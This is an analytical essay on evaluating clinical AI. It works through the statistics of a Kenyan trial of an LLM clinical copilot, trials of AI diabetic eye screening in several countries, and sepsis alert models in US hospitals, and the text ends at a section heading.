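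Other results were more favourable. The physicians reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits and gave the AI group better ratings for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). Some of that difference may reflect better notes rather than better care, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes and lets them copy its suggestions. More direct measures of care differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group got antibiotics, compared with 79% of controls, and there was no clear difference in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

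The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of the visits.

Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Average spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower in the AI group, but this result comes from an unplanned analysis of several types of medicine. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

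### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The AI group had a slightly higher failure rate, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be about 1.08. News accounts differ in which result they report. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

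The likeliest explanation is that the two groups worked in different places. At the Pipeline clinic, AI clinicians saw 90 of the trial's patients and control clinicians saw 585. At the Zimmerman clinic the figures were 1,088 and 401. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
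| Clinic B | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common. Adjusting for clinic shows the benefit because it compares patients within the same clinic. Hemming and Taljaard explain that this adjustment can also change an odds ratio even when the groups are perfectly balanced. This change is small when the outcome is so rare, and it cannot by itself turn apparent harm into benefit.

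The adjusted figure is the better guide and was the researchers' primary analysis, but it is fragile. There were 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, so the data provide little information about how clinicians and clinics differ. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

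Assigning half of the clinicians at each clinic to the AI, as Penda did in the earlier rollout, would have made a large imbalance less likely. It wouldn't have ruled one out, because some clinicians work more shifts than others and some move between clinics.

Missing patients are a smaller concern. The researchers could not reach 61 people in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which would matter only if those people did much worse than everyone else. They also excluded 560 patients who had seen more than one clinician, sometimes for a follow-up review, and some of those patients may have come back because treatment had failed.

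### The earlier study in the same clinics

Korom and colleagues studied Penda's rollout of AI Consult to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors 13% less common in the AI group.

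These results agree with the better ratings in the later trial but have the same weakness, because the physicians saw only the notes. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others reported not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted a prescription they didn't need, so an AI that discouraged unnecessary antibiotics could make a measure such as return visits look worse.

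The two studies tested different interventions, because managers promoted the tool heavily in the first, while the trial added no incentives to use it. The first study may also have weakened the trial's comparison between groups. The trial began four days after the rollout ended, in the same network and with a similar number of clinicians. Unless everyone stayed in the same group, many of the trial's control clinicians had just spent eleven weeks learning from AI Consult. A fault in the record system also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool during the trial, leading to 45 recorded violations.

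### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed in each group to compare two proportions, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the AI. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% requires an n of about 10,800.

That figure treats every patient as independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra one adds less information. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. The trial then needs to be larger by a factor called the design effect:

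Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × ICC

The Kenyan trial analysed about 91 patients per clinician. With an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01, or 1.9:

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group if independent | Patients per group with a design effect of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,800 |

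Agweyu and colleagues planned for the halving of treatment failures in the first row, with a design effect of 1.5, and analysed about 4,700 patients per group. A halving looks optimistic, given that treatment errors fell by only 13% in the earlier study. If failures fell by the same proportion as errors, the third row would apply.

The trial in the second row would need about 41,000 patients in total. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so finding patients would not be hard, but at 91 patients per clinician the trial would also need about 450 clinicians, who would be hard to find. Enrolling more patients per clinician can't solve this, because with 51 clinicians in a group and an ICC of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients would provide no more information than 5,100 independent ones. The true ICC may be lower than 0.01, so a team planning a trial should calculate the sample size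 for several ICC values.

Another option is to enrol patients at higher risk. If treatment would normally fail in 8% of these patients, detecting the same relative reduction (to 6%) takes about 2,500 independent patients per group, less than a quarter as many. The result might not apply to people with milder illnesses, but they have less to gain.

Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in these events. Similarly, the formula shows that detecting a one-quarter reduction from the control group's rate of 0.37% would take about 60,000 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering. NPR quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that about 139,000 patients would be needed.

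### What the Kenyan result could mean

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. Halving treatment failures would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.50, which is just outside the main confidence interval. A second analysis, which pooled the clinics differently, gave an interval of 0.50 to 1.12, so the trial does not firmly rule out even a halving. The researchers estimate that the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

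A small benefit remains quite possible, and the trial had too little power to detect one. The researchers' central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, which would be worth having for $0.04 a patient. But the data are also compatible with no benefit.

Fourteen days may have been too short to see some effects. Treating high blood pressure or diabetes prevents harm over years, so a trial with longer follow-up might detect a benefit. But the early signs are not encouraging. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the AI (4.7% of adults checked, compared with 5.5% of controls), and adults were no more likely to start treatment.

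Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that care at Penda was already good, which would leave less to improve. Penda regularly audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so clinics without such a programme might gain more. But the earlier study's figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, so there seemed to be plenty to correct. Yet only about 2% of control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own. That fits both findings, because correcting an error in the treatment of a cold rarely changes the patient's outcome.

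A newer model might do better than the one Agweyu and colleagues tested, which they identify as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrolment began in April. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. Developers can still use some versions of it, but OpenAI plans to shut these down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) argued that model performance was no longer the limiting factor, even with GPT-4o. The red alerts partly support that view, since most were sound but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. A better model could still help by catching problems that GPT-4o missed. The review of red alerts can't show how many problems GPT-4o missed, because it covered only those that GPT-4o flagged.

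## Measuring follow-up after diabetic eye screening

The Kenyan trial measured patients' health directly and would have needed far more patients to detect a modest effect. Researchers studying diabetic eye screening have mostly measured an earlier step, whether people who need a specialist go to see one. AI could improve attendance even if it were no more accurate than human graders, because patients can learn their result before leaving the clinic.

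### The Tanzanian trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in northern Tanzania, which appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026. It included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* gives the main results:

| | AI pathway | Standard pathway |
|---|---|---|
| People with referable disease who saw a specialist within eight weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
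| Average time from screening to attendance, among those who attended | 10.9 days | 36.9 days |

*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024), the trial's protocol, describes the two pathways. In both, a photographer took two pictures of each eye at the patient's diabetes clinic. In the standard pathway, the team took the pictures back to the referral hospital on a laptop, where a trainee eye doctor graded them. Patients who needed a specialist were told by phone or text message, typically two to four weeks later. In the AI pathway, software called SELENA+ graded the pictures on the spot, and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face.

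Staff used the same counselling script in both groups. It covered what retinopathy is, how it can damage sight, how referral works, and that safe and effective treatments exist. The groups therefore differed in who graded the pictures, when patients got the result, and whether they heard it in person. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences. The International Centre for Eye Health suggests that the timing of the result and its delivery in person may partly explain the gain.

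The gain of 17.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers planned for about 266 people with referable disease in each group. If each group had roughly that many, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 10 to 25 percentage points.

The 26-day gap in waiting time may mostly reflect how long the standard pathway took to produce a result. If patients in that pathway waited 14 to 28 days for a result, those who attended did so about 9 to 23 days after hearing it, compared with 11 days in the AI pathway. Both groups may therefore have acted about equally fast once they knew. The averages also leave out everyone who never attended, so they compare different kinds of patient. To avoid this, Cleland and colleagues planned a further analysis of time to attendance among everyone referred.

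The eight-week limit also meant that patients in the standard pathway typically had only four to six weeks left to attend after they got their results. The researchers chose eight weeks because a shorter limit would have favoured the AI and later visits are harder to attribute to screening. But if many people in the standard group attended in the third month, part of the gain is earlier rather than extra attendance. Except in the most advanced disease, a delay of a few weeks matters much less than never seeing a specialist. Evaluators should therefore count attendance again at six or twelve months.

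### Attendance as a share of whom?

The main attendance rates in the Tanzanian trial are shares of everyone with referable disease, including people whom the software or the trainee doctor had missed. Graders from the English national screening programme determined who had referable disease by examining every photograph from both groups, without seeing the other results. As a secondary outcome, the researchers planned to measure attendance among only the people each pathway referred.

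This matters because two graders may refer different people. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 225 have referable disease. The software has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89%, as SELENA+ did in an earlier study in Zambia. A very cautious human grader refers only the 100 most obvious cases:

| | Software | Cautious grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 207 | 100 |
| False alarms | 85 | 0 |
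| People with disease who attend | 81 | 55 |
| Attendance among everyone referred | 39% | 55% |
| Attendance among everyone with disease | 36% | 24% |

The cautious grader does better on the fourth row, even though 26 fewer people with disease reach a specialist. The software's 39% assumes that people with false alarms attend as often as people with correct referrals, since both groups get the same message. The last row is the better measure, but it is expensive because experts have to grade every photograph, including those that looked healthy.

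The Tanzanian rates already allow for missed disease, so multiplying them by sensitivity would count the missed cases twice. Without that multiplication, 18 and 36 people would see a specialist in the earlier example of a clinic with 100 cases, rather than the 16 and 31 calculated there.

The choice of denominator may also help explain why attendance in the standard pathway was only 18.2%. The researchers had expected 42%, the rate in an earlier screening programme in the same region, but that rate counted only people who had been referred. The trainee doctors would have had to miss more than half of all cases for this difference alone to reduce 42% to 18.2%, so the time limit or the mix of patients probably contributed too.

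The Tanzanian definition of referable disease includes patients whose photographs the expert graders could not read. These patients need a proper examination, but some have healthy retinas, so 35.9% is not strictly the attendance rate among people with retinopathy.

### Immediate results with and without software

An earlier trial in Rwanda, RAIDERS, came closer to testing the timing of the result alone. Ansari and colleagues report in their review of AI for retinopathy that software screened 827 people and found 275 who needed referral. The researchers then randomised only those 275 to receive either the AI's result immediately or referral advice after human grading.

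*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) found that attendance was 51.5% (70 of 136) with an immediate result and 39.6% (55 of 139) with a delayed one. Human grading took three to five days. The odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.61), so the evidence for a difference is fairly weak.

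Everyone in the trial had already tested positive on the same software, so differences in accuracy between the AI and human graders could not affect who entered each group. But the groups received their results in different ways as well as at different times. Patients in the immediate group got a colour-coded report at the clinic, while the others got a text message and a phone call. A report handed to patients may persuade them more than a phone call, regardless of timing.

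Published reviews differ on how long the Rwandan researchers waited for patients to attend. Leigh and colleagues list 12 months, but *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, the 2025 review by Rahmati and colleagues, lists one month. The immediate result probably brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away if 12 months is correct, but with a one-month limit, some patients who didn't get an immediate result may have attended later.

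*Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results* (Pedersen, Cuadros and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google researchers tested giving patients immediate results. Optometrists stood in for the AI software and read each photograph while the patient was still at the clinic. Staff then discussed the result with the patient and, where necessary, booked an eye appointment immediately. Among patients advised to see a specialist within a month, attendance was 72%, compared with a historical baseline of 35%.

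The clinics introduced immediate booking and immediate results together, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much either contributed. It does show that a large improvement is possible without an algorithm. The hospital system adopted the changes widely and extended them to referrals in other specialties.

Software still has a practical advantage, since few diabetes clinics can keep an optometrist on hand to read photographs. A health system that could afford one, or could get immediate readings over a video link, might achieve much of the same gain. An evaluation that compares AI with delayed human grading can't rule this out.

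### Positive results compared with routine referrals

Some studies compare people who tested positive with people who were not tested. The clearest example is ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a children's diabetes centre in Baltimore, which Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. IDx-DR graded photographs of the AI group's eyes during the visit. Staff told the control group to book an examination with an optometrist or ophthalmologist, explained why it mattered, and gave them a handout on how to book one.

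Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of controls within six months. The trial's design almost guaranteed this difference, because the AI group could have the examination without making another trip. The comparison of specialist visits needs more care:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 81 | 82 |
| Referred to an eye care provider | 25 with a positive result | All 82 |
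| Attended within six months | 16 | 18 |
| Reported attendance rate | 64% | 22% |

The AI group's follow-up rate is nearly three times the controls' 22%, but slightly fewer people in the AI group saw a specialist. Most of the 82 controls had no eye disease and no symptoms, so their rate is weak evidence of how many people ignore a positive result.

A fairer comparison counts the people with disease who saw a specialist. The simplest estimate is 16 in the AI group and about 6 in the control group. This assumes that all 25 positive results were correct, that about 25 people in the control group also had disease, and that they saw a specialist at the same rate as other controls, 22%.

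The first assumption is almost certainly wrong. A retina specialist reviewed the AI group's photographs, and Wolf and colleagues used that review to estimate the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. Those figures fit 10 people with disease and 15 without it among the 25 who tested positive. If people with and without disease were equally likely to see a specialist after a positive result, about 6 people with disease saw one in the AI group. On the same assumptions as before, about 2 did in the control group.

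None of the 18 people in the control group who attended had diabetic eye disease. If each had about a 12% chance of having it, as in the AI group, there was roughly a 9% chance of finding none. The trial is too small to give a reliable ratio, but it illustrates how screening can change a specialist's workload. In the AI group, probably about six of the 16 visits were by people with the disease, compared with none of the 18 in the control group.

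### Visits to other clinics

An evaluation can also go wrong by counting only visits to one clinic. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Dow et al., 2023) studied Stanford's screening programme, in which primary care and endocrinology clinics photographed the retinas of 2,243 adults with diabetes. The AI workflow returned results within 48 hours, while workflows that used human graders, either alone or with AI, took up to seven days.

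Of the 279 people who tested positive in the AI workflow, 69.2% saw an ophthalmologist somewhere within 90 days. The threefold gain that the researchers report is based on a narrower count, which includes only visits to the university's own eye institute:

| Workflow | Tested positive | Attended the university eye institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 279 | 99 (35.5%) |
| Human | 117 | 14 (12.0%) |
| Hybrid | 103 | 12 (11.7%) |

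About 193 people in the AI workflow saw an ophthalmologist, so roughly 94 of them, or nearly half, went to an outside clinic. The threefold gain would apply to overall attendance only if people in the other workflows had used outside clinics in the same proportion. If those people used outside clinics more, the overall gain was smaller. In the extreme case, there would have been no gain if 67 of the 117 people in the human workflow had seen an ophthalmologist elsewhere.

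Where patients went also depended partly on their doctors. In a phone survey, 70.5% of patients who had followed up said they chose the location based on their primary care referral. If doctors began sending more patients to the university after the AI was introduced, the university's attendance rate would have risen even if no additional patients saw a specialist.

The pandemic may also have affected the comparison. The programme began in September 2019, and Leigh and colleagues report that human grading covered the first 18 months, before the AI was introduced. That period includes the first year of Covid-19, when many people avoided clinics, so attendance could have recovered afterwards even without the AI.

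The hybrid workflow also used AI but took up to a week to return results, so its low follow-up rate suggests that speed mattered. However, its patients were different because it counted people with ungradable photographs as needing referral. A better evaluation would use insurance claims or a phone survey to find visits to any eye clinic by patients in all three workflows.

### Pooling the studies

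Leigh and colleagues combined six studies with 2,447 patients in total. They calculated a relative risk of 1.89 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), meaning that attendance was 89% higher in the AI pathways. The Tanzanian results came too late for the review. An I² of 92% indicates that chance accounts for only about 8% of the variation between the six results, and the individual ratios show why:

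| Study | Comparator pathway | Attendance with AI | Attendance without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Trained staff grade photographs | 89.1% | 70.9% | 1.3 |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | Result three to five days later | 51.5% | 39.6% | 1.3 |
| China | Human graders | 77.8% | 58.4% | 1.3 |
| Baltimore (ACCESS) | Everyone referred without screening | 64.0% | 21.7% | 2.9 |
| St Louis | Everyone referred without screening | 55.4% | 18.7% | 3.0 |
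| Stanford | Human graders, university visits only | 35.5% | 12.0% | 3.0 |

Three studies found a ratio of about 1.3 and three found about 3, so the pooled ratio of 1.89 doesn't match the result of any single study. In Baltimore and St Louis, the AI pathway replaced a system in which everyone with diabetes was told to book an eye examination, so these two studies test whether screening at the clinic works better than a general referral. The studies in Rwanda and China are more relevant to people who run a programme that already takes photographs and want to know whether AI would improve attendance.

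The Thai study also compared AI with human graders, but the size of the gain in attendance is uncertain because Leigh and colleagues give attendance without AI as 70.9% in one passage and 77.3% in another. The gain is 18 percentage points with the lower figure and 12 with the higher.

Tanzania's ratio is 2.0, even though both groups had screening and the denominators match. AI probably helps more in a programme whose results take weeks to reach patients than in one that already delivers them in a few days.

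Leigh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, having found the largest gains where AI replaced routine referral and smaller ones where human graders already worked. They attribute the benefit to redesigning the care pathway rather than to the diagnostic technology alone. They also note that four of the six studies gave patients other help. The Thai hospital sent automatic text reminders, the St Louis clinic phoned patients to schedule appointments, the Chinese programme gave them treatment advice written with a language model, and ACCESS taught them about their results. The control group in ACCESS also got scripted education, so the difference in help between the groups was smaller than in the other three studies.

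The review rates the evidence as low certainty, partly because the results vary so much and partly because studies with disappointing results may not have been published. The review did not test its explanations statistically because six studies are too few. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since a clinic where 77% of patients already attend cannot improve by 42 percentage points.

### One extra attendance for every four people referred

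Leigh and colleagues also report a pooled gain of 24 percentage points in completed referrals. This means one additional completed referral for about every four patients referred, not every four screened, as they write. If 20% of the people screened need referral, one additional attendance requires screening about 21 people. In Tanzania, where the researchers expected 22.5% of participants to have referable disease, a gain of 17.7 points means one more person with disease is seen for about every 25 screened. At that rate, a health system that budgeted for one extra visit per four people screened would expect about six times as many extra visits as it would get.

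Even the corrected figure gives a fair comparison only when both pathways refer similar numbers of people. ACCESS had the largest gain of the pooled studies, at 42 points, although its AI group made two fewer specialist visits than the control group.

Rahmati and colleagues' review reports a pooled odds ratio of 1.89, the same number as Leigh and colleagues' relative risk, but the two measures are not equivalent when attendance is common. In RAIDERS, for example, attendance was 30% higher with an immediate result, but the odds ratio was 1.62.

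More seriously, the pooled odds ratio mixes two outcomes. Some studies measured whether people with diabetes completed a screening examination, and others measured whether people with a positive result went on to see a specialist. The review also reports the two separately:

| Outcome | Studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed screening | 3 | 13.99 | 1.93 to 101.12 |
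| Saw a specialist | 4 | 4.04 | 1.87 to 8.71 |
| All combined | 6 | 1.89 | 1.78 to 2.01 |

ACCESS appears in the first two rows. The combined result is lower than either separate result, which should not happen if all three analyses weight the studies the same way. The most likely explanation is that the combined analysis gave nearly all the weight to one study at Johns Hopkins, which supplied 17,590 of the 20,108 patients. That study compared eye examination rates at clinics with and without AI (54.5% and 40.3%), so it did not specifically measure follow-up after a positive result. The combined result's narrow confidence interval reflects the size of the Johns Hopkins study rather than agreement among the six studies.

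Rahmati and colleagues also judged the RAIDERS trial to have a high risk of bias, citing a 60.4% dropout rate. That is exactly the share of the trial's control group who did not attend the eye clinic, so the reviewers seem to have counted the trial's main outcome as missing data. Leigh and colleagues rated the same trial as having a low risk of bias.

### Why patients might attend

Leigh and colleagues explain the results with the COM-B model, a general theory of behaviour change. In this model, people do something (behaviour, B) when they have the capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M) to do it. Capability includes knowledge and physical ability. Opportunity covers outside circumstances, such as transport, appointments and help from other people. Motivation includes deliberate decisions, habits and emotions.

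| Part of the model | Why a patient might not attend | What an AI-enabled pathway could change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does not know that retinopathy is treatable, or where the hospital is | Staff explain the result and the referral in person |
| Opportunity | Never gets the result, or has no appointment | The result comes before the patient leaves, and staff book the visit |
| Motivation | Sees well and feels no urgency | The patient gets a personal report showing disease |

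Some direct evidence supports the first two rows. Before the Tanzanian trial, researchers interviewed 300 patients in the local screening programme. Patients were more likely to attend if they understood that retinopathy can be treated or knew where the referral hospital was. Cleland and colleagues also note that Tanzania has no widely available postal service and that many older and poorer patients have little or no access to a phone. Some people in the standard pathway may never have learned that they needed a specialist.

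An evaluator can easily record how many results reach patients and when. Suppose 100 people need referral, 60 of them are told their result and 30 of those attend. Attendance is 30% overall but 50% among those who were told. Better counselling could help the 30 who were told but did not attend, while the other 40 first need to be told their result.

COM-B helps researchers list possible explanations, but it doesn't show which are correct. Almost any successful change to a clinic would fit under at least one of its three headings. Leigh and colleagues place the effect of an immediate result under capability, though it could equally increase motivation, because the news is fresh, or opportunity, because the patient is still with someone who can book an appointment.

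They recommend factorial trials, which test several changes at once. A simple version would randomise patients to an immediate or delayed result, and separately to have an appointment booked for them or to book their own:

| | Immediate result | Delayed result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff book the appointment | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Patient books the appointment | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 shows the effect of timing, and comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of booking. Both comparisons use every patient, so the trial needs no more patients than a trial of one change, provided that neither change alters the effect of the other. Testing whether booking matters only for patients with an immediate result would require a larger trial. A third comparison, between the software and an on-site human grader, would show whether the AI adds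 anything beyond speed.

### What Stanford changed in its second year

Faster results help only patients whose photographs the software can grade. In the first year of Stanford's programme, it could grade just 62.3%. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme responded by introducing targeted staff training and reports on how much each camera was used, and by expanding to more sites.

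The share of gradable photographs rose from 62.3% to 71.2%, and the number of patient encounters rose by 21.9%. If the share of gradable photographs applies to encounters, about 39% more patients would have a usable AI result (1.219 × 71.2 ÷ 62.3). If accuracy and attendance did not change, about 39% more people with disease would also see a specialist after a positive AI result.

Some of the increase in encounters must have come from the new sites rather than from the reports or training. The study also had no control group, so the clinics might have got better at taking photographs through practice alone. Chen and colleagues measured gradability and encounters, but not whether more patients attended an eye clinic. Still, the changes cost little compared with developing a new algorithm and addressed a step at which the programme was losing more than a third of its patients.

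### Treatment and sight

None of these studies shows that AI-supported screening saves sight. The Tanzanian researchers planned to record the treatment recommended to each patient and whether the patient started it, but they warned in advance that the trial was too small to test for a difference in treatment or vision.

By a rough calculation, the trial was far too small to detect an effect on vision. Each group had 266 people with referable disease, of whom about 95 attended follow-up in the AI pathway and 48 in the standard one. If a third of those who attended needed treatment and got it, the AI pathway would have led to about 16 more people being treated. If treatment prevents substantial vision loss in 5 of every 100 people over three years, as in the earlier example, those extra treatments would have prevented it in fewer than one person in the whole trial.

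The benefit could be larger over a longer period, because untreated disease continues to damage the retina. Some patients may also benefit in ways unrelated to diabetes. A patient whose photograph was ungradable because of a cataract might regain sight through surgery. The benefit could be smaller if most of the extra patients had disease that needed only monitoring, or if the hospital could not treat them promptly.

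These questions are more pressing now that the Tanzanian health ministry has committed to introducing AI into eye screening in several regions. The expansion will involve many more patients than the trial did, so it could provide better evidence if the eye clinics record each patient's diagnosis, the treatment advised, the date treatment began, and vision a year or more later. The same records would show which groups of patients still stay away, a question that Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) addresses in the United States. They would also improve economic models. Most of these models assume equal attendance with and without AI or leave attendance out, according to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

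With a stepped rollout, the ministry could compare the number of people treated per 1,000 with diabetes between regions that have started and regions that have not. Eye clinics in both would need to start keeping these records before the first launch.

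## Measuring whether hospital alerts lead to timely action

An evaluation of a hospital alert has to measure delays as well as the number of patients who get the right care. A ward patient with sepsis may have only hours to get treatment, whereas people with diabetic eye disease usually have weeks to reach a specialist.

### The steps between an alert and an outcome

| Step | Rate to measure | Delay to measure |
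|---|---|---|
| Fired | Patients with the condition who had an alert | From the alert until the condition is obvious without it |
| Seen | Alerts that someone opened | From the alert to its opening |
| Judged | Opened alerts with a recorded judgement | From opening to judgement |
| Acted on | Correct alerts followed by a bedside visit, test or treatment order | From judgement to order |
| Treated in time | Patients who needed treatment and got it before a set deadline | From order to first dose or procedure |
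| Outcome changed | Deaths or disability, compared with similar patients who had no alert | Long enough for the outcome to occur |

Software logs can show when staff saw and assessed an alert. The patient's record shows orders and treatments, but doctors would have ordered some of these without the alert, so the evaluator needs the same data for patients without alerts.

Reported response rates to alerts vary widely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts from another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The two figures measure different steps, and a clinician can acknowledge an alert with one click,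 without reading it. A hospital could raise acknowledgement to 100% by blocking the screen until someone clicks, but patients might be no better off.

Average response times can also mislead, because they usually leave out alerts that nobody answered. Johns Hopkins clinicians judged 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, so the median delay was just under an hour when unanswered alerts are included. A hospital that answered only one alert in five, but always within ten minutes, would report a shorter average response time while helping fewer patients.

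### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when researchers tested it in 2021. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems. At each one, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and calculated how an alert set at that score would perform:

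| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
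| Median head start over clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

Wong and colleagues do not report the share flagged or the lower sensitivity, but both follow from their other figures.

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had a positive predictive value of 7–14% when also set to catch 60% of cases. But the 60% figure overstates how many cases the new version catches, because the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. The software cannot predict reliably in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Faster blood tests might help such a hospital more than further work on the model.

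An alert's head start determines how quickly staff need to respond. Half of the correct alerts at Emory came less than 1.4 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria or a clinician ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, whichever came first. A three-hour limit for judging alerts would be too long there, but often short enough at Michigan. Hospitals should therefore set response deadlines from their own data. They also can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold, since the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals.

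The software updates its scores every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts are false.

A silent test at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and New Hampshire shows how the choice of patients affects measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, so the software could score well overall by separating them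 from inpatients. Hospitals that want an alert for their wards should therefore test it on ward patients.

At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one case. Correctly flagged patients were flagged a median of 3.4 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis, but for a quarter of them it was less than an hour.

Neither study measured whether patients did better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) tries to measure this at one health system. The researchers built a statistical model from 86,884 earlier hospital stays and used it to predict outcomes for 14,254 stays that took place after clinicians could see Epic's scores. The death rate was 1.21%, compared with a predicted 1.82%.

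That is a third fewer deaths among all inpatients, which is hard to believe. Sepsis plays a part in roughly a third to a half of US hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent most sepsis-related deaths. Part of the difference may be seasonal, because the earlier period included a whole winter, while the later one ran from 21 August to 26 December and missed the months when respiratory infections are often at their worst.

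### Why prompt confirmation may mark easier cases

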